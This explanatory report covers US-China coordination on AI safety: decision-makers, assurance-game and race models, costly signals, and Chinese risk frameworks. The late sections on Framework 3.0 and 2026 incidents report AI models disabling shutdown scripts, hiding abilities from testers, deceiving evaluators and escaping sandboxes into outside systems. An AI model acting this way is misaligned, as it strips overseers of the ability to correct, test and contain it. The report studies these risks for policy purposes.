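# US-China coordination on AI safety and the part played by Chinese views of AI risk

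## Who decides on AI safety in China and the United States, and what coordination means

US-China coordination on AI safety means any joint effort by the two countries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from talks between experts to a treaty. Companies in these two countries build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so an agreement that excluded either country would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Officials from the two governments first met to discuss the subject in 2024, and the two presidents agreed on a new dialogue in 2026. How far coordination can go depends partly on what people in China think about the risks and which of those people have power.

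### Dangers both governments could want to avoid

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, someone uses a model to find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale than human hackers could alone. In biological and chemical misuse, a person with little training makes a weapon with a model's guidance. Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons, intelligence or command systems speeds up or misreads a crisis and leads the two militaries into a fight that neither government wanted.

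Officials on both sides have acknowledged much of this in public. TC260, a Chinese standards committee under the country's internet regulator, warns of automated, large-scale cyberattacks in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and asks whether AI that improves itself will develop beyond what humans can foresee and control. President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. China, but not the United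 States, is listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the report.

Even a danger that both governments recognise can be awkward to discuss. Cyberattack is the obvious case, because each state has its own hackers and guards what it knows about AI and hacking. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society's mid-2026 map of the two bureaucracies, says that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest place to begin technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain those capabilities. It describes cyber as especially sensitive after Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

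### Forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

"Coordination" covers very different arrangements, ranked below by how much each government gives up and how much it has to rely on the other.

1. Exchanging information. Officials or experts explain how they see a danger, or how they test for it. Nobody has to behave differently afterwards, and the main cost is the chance of giving away a secret.
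2. Warning of incidents. Each government undertakes to tell the other when something serious goes wrong, over a direct line that somebody answers. The two have to settle beforehand what counts as serious.
3. Common tests. Both countries run the same tests, or tests with comparable scores, so that a result from Shanghai means something in Washington. This takes competent testers in both places, and some tests are sensitive in themselves. The US government's benchmark for AI hacking ability, for instance, is classified, because its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations.
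4. Agreed red lines. The two governments name a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show. Each then has to trust the other to keep its word.
5. Verified limits on development. The two governments cap what developers may build, or how fast, and each has some means of checking that the other complies.

In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a weak form of coordination. He expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to share testing methods and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, the Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a testing method is an exchange of information, and the method becomes a common test only when both sides use it.

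Governments need not work through the list in order. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments reached this red line without common tests or an incident channel for AI. According to the Asia Society, it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. It may have been possible because it did not limit the development of frontier models.

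Specialists do not expect the strong forms of coordination soon. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, thinks that what each country does at home will matter most for now. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide for American officials written after the presidents' May 2026 summit, he doubts that either country will say "We do X because you've promised to do it too." The Asia Society analysts foresee a patchwork of channels between technical bodies, some political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures, which would take at least one to two years to build. Loss of control reaches the agenda only in their most optimistic scenario.

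### Who speaks for China

In China, the leaders of the Communist Party, above all Xi Jinping, decide AI safety policy. State ministries write most of the rules, but the Party directs the ministries through reporting lines or internal Party committees. Leaders set the broad direction at meetings such as the July 2024 plenum, whose resolution called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng described this as one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders.

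Several senior officials under Xi share responsibility for AI. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, chairs the Party commission above the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and technology planning. He Lifeng, another vice premier, handles economic talks with the United States and is Bessent's usual counterpart. The Asia Society analysts believe Xi divided responsibility for AI deliberately, and that this limits what any one negotiator can deliver.

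The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most influence over safety rules of any Chinese agency. It writes and enforces the binding regulations, and developers of public generative AI services must register with it and pass its security assessment. For most of the past five years it focused on political content. Sheehan finds that over roughly the last two it has also turned to other dangers, including cyberattacks and AI agents. The CAC has near-direct access to Xi through Cai Qi, but little experience of technical talks with foreign officials.

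TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turns the CAC's general requirements into tests and procedures. Its standards are often formally voluntary, but according to Ng, developers have followed them when assessing their own models for the regulator. Adding a risk to a TC260 standard can therefore lead to companies having to check for it. A new TC260 working group on AI safety is drafting standards from the committee's list of risks, and Sheehan expects the group to matter a good deal for frontier AI.

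The other ministries have narrower parts:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across government. The leadership never made this role public, and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. Sheehan considers the commission a logical leader for a Chinese delegation.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the voice that foreigners hear most. It represents China in AI talks but lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the regulators or the army.
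- The Ministry of Commerce has real instruments in China's own export controls and trade rules, though the planning commission can step in when a case is sensitive.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where AI is heading and pays for major projects. Its hand in domestic regulation has weakened since a 2023 reorganisation.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such bodies may rarely meet Americans and still constrain what the diplomats can offer.

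Experts outside the ministries have influence but no authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, has staff who can evaluate models, and in July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI. A few academics have unusual access to officials. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and leads a think tank that the foreign ministry relies on. The think tank's honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits people like these with bringing about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025 as their counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing bodies and does no testing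 itself, though several of its members do. Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

Companies know their own models best and help write the rules, but they cannot commit the state to anything. According to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), ten of the 17 firms that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the CAC's standards of March 2025. A warning from Yao about loss of control is evidence of what a well-placed scientist believes, and perhaps of what leaders hear, but a binding CAC rule based on the same warning would change what every developer has to do.

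### Who speaks for the United States

Authority in the United States is also divided, and it shifted several times during 2026, though Trump makes the final decisions. In September he ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so "super intelligence" in American documents does not imply AI beyond human ability. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

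The people around Trump disagree about AI oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among those who have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of anything that might slow development. Bessent leads the dialogue with China because it grew out of his trade negotiations, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his staff is small.

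Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is in a small Commerce Department centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI). It cannot block a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. ABC News reported that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that it had no permanent leader in November 2026. It had also stopped publishing its research. The White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which might give the centre more influence or less independence. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency also has expertise, and has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological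 risks since April 2024.

Asia Society analysts call the two countries' common problem an "expertise-authority gap". In each country, few people have both the expertise to test models and the authority to make decisions. An agreement between the two presidents may therefore lead to a meeting but leave no one able to carry out the meeting's decisions. Mistrust is the deeper obstacle, as the analysts acknowledge, but the gap would remain even if both leaders were sincere.

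### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" covers harm in general, including accidents, while "security" often implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy explained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

TC260's 2026 framework includes the principle 坚持发展和安全并重, in which 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". An engineer would take "give equal weight to development and safety" as advice to test a model properly before releasing it. If the last word is "security", the principle sounds like a state doctrine that economic growth must not leave the country open to its enemies. The English text of the 2024 edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, uses both words, with "safety" in the title and "equal emphasis on development and security" in the principles.

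Because of this ambiguity, the list of risks in a Chinese document is a better guide to what it covers than the word in its title. The China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were too quick to see agreement in Chinese statements about AI safety. Its main evidence was the CAC's March 2025 standards, which list 31 risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The standards are good evidence of what Chinese companies had to test for in 2025, but weaker evidence that officials care about nothing else, since TC260 has written at length about loss of control under the same regulator's guidance.

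### Three tracks of talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and they are the only kind in which a state can commit itself. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Track 2 talks include only private experts. Examples are the meetings at which Yao and Western scientists have signed joint statements on red lines.

The less official tracks exist largely because of a problem that Sheehan sees throughout the Chinese system, which is that people with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to Americans, while those who are good at it often lack power. Scientists in a Track 2 meeting can work out a sensible test, but someone then has to take the idea to an official, and retired officials are useful for this. At the Xiangshan Forum, an annual defence conference in Beijing, the former ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai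 said in September 2026 that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. The remark was not an offer from the Chinese government, but ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported it as a sign of thinking among people with ties to that government.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest models are American and mostly closed, meaning their developers keep the trained parameters secret and sell access. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are Chinese and some months behind. American companies have more computing power, and US export controls keep the most advanced chips from China. After attending Shanghai's annual AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues concluded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that China's shortage of computing power is real and that Chinese developers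 are adapting to it.

Chinese models are already strong enough to raise the dangers described above. The Shanghai company MiniMax said in December 2026 that its new M4 model could find serious unknown flaws in widely used software and chain them to break out of a closed test environment. It held some capabilities back from the public version. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek now delay publishing the parameters of their most advanced models. Nobody can recall parameters once others have copied them, so an incident warning about an open-weight model may come too late to contain it. A lead of some months is also shorter than the year or two that the Asia Society analysts allow for building even modest arrangements, so developers in both countries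 would probably have a dangerous capability before the two governments agreed what to do about it.

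## Why each side's beliefs about the other matter

Two governments can both want AI developed more carefully and still race, because each expects the other to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how. Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to hold back. Holding back means accepting some limit on frontier AI that slows its development. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country whose choices are the rows. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

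| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best when both hold back, because that reduces a danger they share. A country that races alone gains a lead but still faces the risks of systems it built in a hurry. If both race, neither gains much of a lead and the danger is greater. A country that holds back alone falls behind, and an accident abroad can still harm it.

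Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it does not. The choice therefore depends on p, the probability a government assigns to the other side holding back. Holding back yields 4 if the other side also holds back and 0 if it races, an average of 4p. Racing yields 3 if the other side holds back and 2 if it races, an average of p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

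Suppose the US and China each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, each expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would have preferred 4. If each puts the chance at 70%, the expected payoffs are 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so both hold back. The change in their beliefs about each other changes the outcome, even though their preferences and capabilities stay the same.

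An American official who underrates Chinese concern about safety will therefore set p too low and may recommend racing against a government that would have reciprocated restraint. A Chinese official who dismisses American warnings as marketing will make the same mistake. But p also depends on what each side expects the other to do. Chinese leaders could worry a great deal about loss of control and still race because they expect the Americans to. American officials have to judge what Chinese leaders expect the United States to do, as well as what those leaders want.

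*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study of a two-country race, concludes that incentives will favour speed until the countries coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But the study's model assumes that both governments see the risks and benefits identically, so it cannot represent a government that misjudges its rival.

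### Catching cheats, and the prisoner's dilemma

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. A side's payoff is a if both hold back, b if it holds back alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which is about competing companies, states that cooperating is rational when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d, where p is the probability that the other side holds back. Cooperation becomes easier when p, a or b rises, or when c or d falls.

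Inspection mainly affects b, because a side that catches cheating early can speed up again before it has lost much. If this raises the worst payoff from 0 to 1, holding back yields 3p + 1 on average, compared with p + 2 for racing, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The two governments that gave each other a 60% chance of holding back would now hold back, even though they trust each other no more than before. Early detection should also reduce what a cheater gains. If the payoff from racing alone fell from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would fall further, to 40%. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that affect whether states cooperate.

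If racing alone is instead worth 5 in the table, racing brings 3p + 2 on average. Restraint brings 4p, which is higher only if p is greater than 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Racing is therefore the best choice whatever the other side does, even though both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This situation is the prisoner's dilemma. A government certain of its rival's restraint would still race, to get 5 instead of 4, so better understanding cannot produce restraint by itself. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating or a benefit that only cooperating countries receive.

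Repeated rounds can also help. Suppose that each government holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A country that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while a country that keeps its word gets 4 each time. A government does better by keeping its word if it values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. This works only if there is a next round in which the other side can retaliate. Some writers expect the first country with very powerful AI to gain an advantage so large that the others could never counter it, and a government that believed this would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

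### The security dilemma

Rousseau described what is now called an assurance game, in which hunters can trap a stag if all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the story to explain why states with a common interest still fail to act on it. Even a hunter who prefers stag to rabbit may leave his post because he thinks another will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave.

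States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws lets a country repair its own networks and break into another country's, and a foreign observer cannot easily tell which use the model's owners intend.

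Leaders who do not see the dilemma make it worse, because they assume the other side knows their intentions are peaceful and so take any objection as proof of hostility. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Its writer considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but not if neither did. A government that reasons this way about AI assumes, without noticing, that there is no chance of mutual restraint.

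In Jervis's account, fear of being exploited (the 0 in the table) is the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was safe enough to wait, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. By this logic, the country ahead in AI is better placed to take the first step towards coordination, unless its leaders believe that a few months' lead is all that protects them.

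A government can also think too well of its rival. Suppose the true chance that China will hold back is 30%, but Washington believes it is 80%. Washington holds back expecting an average payoff of 3.2 but gets 1.2, when racing would have brought 2.3. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances, partly because they blamed the previous war on misunderstanding. An accurate estimate of the chance that China will hold back helps, and that estimate might be low.

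### Knowing how strong a rival is

Learning how strong a rival is can do harm, even when learning what it wants would help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

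For two teams with enmity (e) of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a risk of disaster that depends on what each team knows. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity in this last case lowers the risk to 23%.

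In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race and reaches a more hopeful result. It finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. In one plotted case with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer at the point where a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale up to 1.44, gives about a 65% chance of winning.

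Accurate information about a rival can calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that the Soviet Union did not have. The United States believed it was behind and built rapidly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information would have calmed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik correctly showed the Americans that a rival was close, and they hurried to launch a satellite of their own.

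American and Chinese AI developers are only months apart. Evidence that the gap had nearly closed could make both governments less careful, if they thought a small lead would matter a great deal. They can discuss which dangers they each fear with less of this risk, because they need not reveal how good either country's models are.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make and go back on without penalty. A government that planned to race would also declare support for safe AI, so the declaration alone is weak evidence about p. A costly signal, as defined by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss. To be good evidence of restraint, it must also be less attractive to a government that plans to race than to one that means to hold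 back. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are.

Talk still has some value. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that statements a state can make without giving anything up can change how an adversary judges its intentions. Regular meetings also give each side a chance to notice when the other's aims change.

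*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by making a promise that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, and sink costs by spending immediately on something like mobilising troops. CSET adds installment costs, which a state bears later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can recover through its later conduct. CSET's AI examples include public commitments to test models, licensing rules for algorithms, and continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.

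In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that sunk costs would work, because a state that planned to dominate would gladly accept them to keep its rivals calm. Such a state has even more to gain from its rivals' patience than an honest one does. The penalty therefore has to come from breaking the promise, and it has to be large. One of their suggestions is escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets that it would get back if it kept its word and lose if it didn't. Their hardest case assumes that rivals are sure the United States will get AI that powerful. If rivals are unsure, as is likely, more modest steps could be enough.

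A voluntary US review of new models gives China little evidence of American intentions, because a company can stop cooperating and a president can end the scheme. An act of Congress allowing the government's testing centre to block a release would be stronger evidence, because American companies could lose sales under it and repeal would take another vote. Letting outside inspectors confirm that a large data centre was keeping to an agreed limit would be stronger still, since it would put commercial and military secrets at risk. A proposal to freeze both countries' AI capabilities at their current levels would be weak evidence if it came from the country that is ahead, since it would keep its lead.

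On the Chinese side, a paragraph about loss of control in a voluntary framework is weak evidence of concern because the framework binds no one. A binding rule from the internet regulator would be harder to dismiss, especially if the regulator publicly used it to delay a leading company's model. Delaying the release of a model's parameters, as MiniMax and DeepSeek have reportedly done, gives up some users and influence abroad, but it may also suit the companies commercially. Slow progress caused by a chip shortage is not evidence of concern, because the shortage would equally slow a government determined to race. A penalty that Beijing imposed in secret would cost a Chinese company money, but Washington would learn nothing from it.

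### Objections

In the assurance game, each government needs evidence of what the other wants rather than binding promises, because a government that prefers joint restraint will keep to it out of self-interest for as long as it expects the same in return. Chinese statements are some evidence of that preference, and orders that cost Chinese companies money are better evidence. Many American sceptics would say that stated views do not bind an authoritarian state. Xi Jinping can drop a policy that his scientists and standards committees endorsed, and no voter can punish him for it. Leaders certainly find it harder to tie their own hands where domestic audiences have so little power, but American presidents' hands are not tied very tightly either. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seemed to gain by it. Neither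 statements nor orders can show that China's preference will last. Jervis makes this point about every state, since no government can bind its successors, and it is a good reason to want inspection as well as trust.

A prize is worth less if it may destroy the winner. Leaders who care more about winning than about risk may still value racing alone at 5, in which case learning about the other side changes nothing. But if racing pays as before when it goes well and 0 when it ends in catastrophe, racing alone is worth less than 4 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in five, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The required trust starts out high, with p having to exceed 86% when the risk is 25%, and 55% when it is 40%. If leaders think a catastrophe is far worse than losing and score it at −10, joint restraint becomes the best outcome once the risk exceeds one in fifteen.

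*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a model on the same idea, that loss of control threatens both the developer and its rival, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. With that risk, a side that races alone scores 4.25 in the example here if catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and 2.75 if catastrophe scores −10. The objection therefore depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and those beliefs can change. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that speed is clearly good even for a selfish racer.

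Whether restraint is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, also depends on the danger. Restraint on biological misuse looks like one, but restraint on hacking tools may not be, because a leader who fears accidents might still want to be the only one with such tools.

A state that knows its rival's fears can exploit them. If Washington concludes that Beijing badly needs an agreement, it can threaten to walk away unless Beijing makes concessions. Jervis recognized this danger, which is greatest when both sides think that racing each other would be worse than being left behind. They are then playing Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Joint work on safety also risks exposing sensitive information and advancing a rival's capabilities, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical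 Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

Even an honest warning can backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), from Renmin University in Beijing, presents an economic model of a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Its rival learns that the danger is real and that the laboratory is probably ahead. If the evidence is strong enough that the laboratory has a lead the rival can still close, the rival sometimes speeds up. In the model, laboratories with the most to lose therefore withhold such evidence more often.

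In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel to public warnings can sharply reduce how often each public warning sets off a sprint. In the same model, if a laboratory gains from speaking only by making a shared accident less likely, its warnings lower the expected risk overall, even though some of them provoke the rival. To guard against exploitation, Jervis proposes splitting a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see the other keep its part before risking much. In the assurance game, knowing that the other side is frightened gives no reason to race, because if p rises to 1, holding back yields 4 and racing yields 3. A rival can use that fear when racing alone is the best outcome or joint racing is the worst.

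The remaining objection is that a state is not one player, since companies build the models and the officials who deal with those companies disagree among themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms in a large enough market will race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) even when reaching it has negative expected value for them. Askell and colleagues add that a company can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee the effects of neglecting safety.

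The model's p can reflect both Washington's intentions and its control over American companies. Suppose Beijing thinks it 90% likely that Washington wants restraint, and 70% likely that Washington could impose it on them if it did. Then p is 63%, just under the threshold, so Beijing races even though it thinks well of American intentions. A law that bound companies would raise the 70%, but more friendly talk between diplomats would not. Foreign observers may also not distinguish a company from its government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. An American company that races ahead can therefore make Beijing think restraint by Washington less likely, even if Washington had no say in the company's decision.

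## What Chinese government documents say about AI risk

Chinese official texts on AI vary widely in how binding they are. The internet regulator can punish companies that break a regulation. A resolution of the Communist Party's leadership sets priorities for ministries but imposes no duties on companies. Most of the detailed official writing about extreme risks is in technical guidance, which developers may ignore until a regulator turns it into a rule.

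### What the leadership has asked for

The resolution that the Party's Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024 mentions AI safety oversight in a single clause, in a passage on public security that also covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The resolution also lists AI among the strategic industries to promote and mentions generative AI in a passage on managing the internet. The clause on AI safety sets no deadline and names no agency, so ministries could do a lot or very little and still comply.

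Xi Jinping went further in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. He said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Much of the rest of his remarks was about catching up in advanced chips and basic software, and putting AI to use. By September 2026, TC260, the standards committee of the internet regulator (CAC), had put the request about monitoring and warning almost word for word into its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, under the principle of preventing loss of control.

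The national emergency plan that the Party and the State Council revised in early 2025 also includes AI safety among the risks for authorities to watch. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on emergency response for AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Two months later the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first central government policy document to single out that danger. The white paper's sections on biological weapons and cyberspace do not mention AI.

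### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's framework is the fullest official account of AI risk. The committee has published a new, non-binding version each September since 2024.

TC260 included loss of control in the first version of its framework. It would not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0, the scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. TC260 also added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's governing principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this change a "major leap". Wang wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

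Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. TC260 sorts them into classes by where the trouble comes from:

- Inherent risks arise in the technology. They include opaque reasoning, poisoned training data, and defects in an open-source model that spread to everything people build on it.
- Application risks arise from use. Among them are illegal content, cyberattacks, "malicious models" that criminals train for themselves, and terrorists who get weapons knowledge from a model that can retrieve documents.
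- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as falling demand for labour or emotional dependence on chatbots. Loss of control belongs here.

The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures. To guard against weapons misuse, TC260 asks developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. To guard against loss of control, it calls for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. For defects in open-source models, it recommends only stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

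Some of these measures would be much easier to check than others. An inspector could ask a company to show that its shutdown switch works, though the switch would not stop copies of an open-weight model that other people are running. It would be far harder to show that an enormous training set contains nothing that would help someone make chemical weapons.

TC260 also proposed grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists five grades ranging from low risk to extremely serious risk. A small model that controls a chemical plant might rank high because of its use, and a chatbot with 300 million users because of its scale. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and it leaves the thresholds to each industry's regulators. But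 ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

In Framework 3.0, TC260 treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. A box in the text describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 now lists deceiving evaluators and refusing users' instructions among the inherent risks of models.

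Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had said much the same two weeks earlier. She told reporters that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and called for high vigilance, according to the Guangming Daily's website, 光明网, in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Two incidents that summer had given officials reason for concern. The Straits Times reported that escaped OpenAI agents intruded into the model repository Hugging Face in July and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British government test sandbox in August.

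Framework 3.0 still favours AI development. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision. In the same paragraph it calls for work on common norms for catastrophic AI risks. It also counts export controls as a safety risk, because certain countries could cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American negotiator who agreed to work through the Chinese list of risks would also have to discuss American export controls.

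### What binds a company

The CAC's binding rules are mostly about other things. Companies must register their services, pass the security assessment and label AI-generated content. A 2026 regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the regulator dropped requirements from the final version that companies would have found hard to meet at scale, and strengthened the protection of children. None of these rules appears to make a model's release depend on tests for loss of control or weapons knowledge.

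The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research and improving the monitoring of risks. *AI Safety in China* treats the clause as a signal because it gives developers no new duties.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They call for developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines have less legal force than a regulation, but they come closer to addressing loss of control than any of the CAC's binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as part of a pattern in which the CAC, after its rules on generative AI, held back from new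 binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

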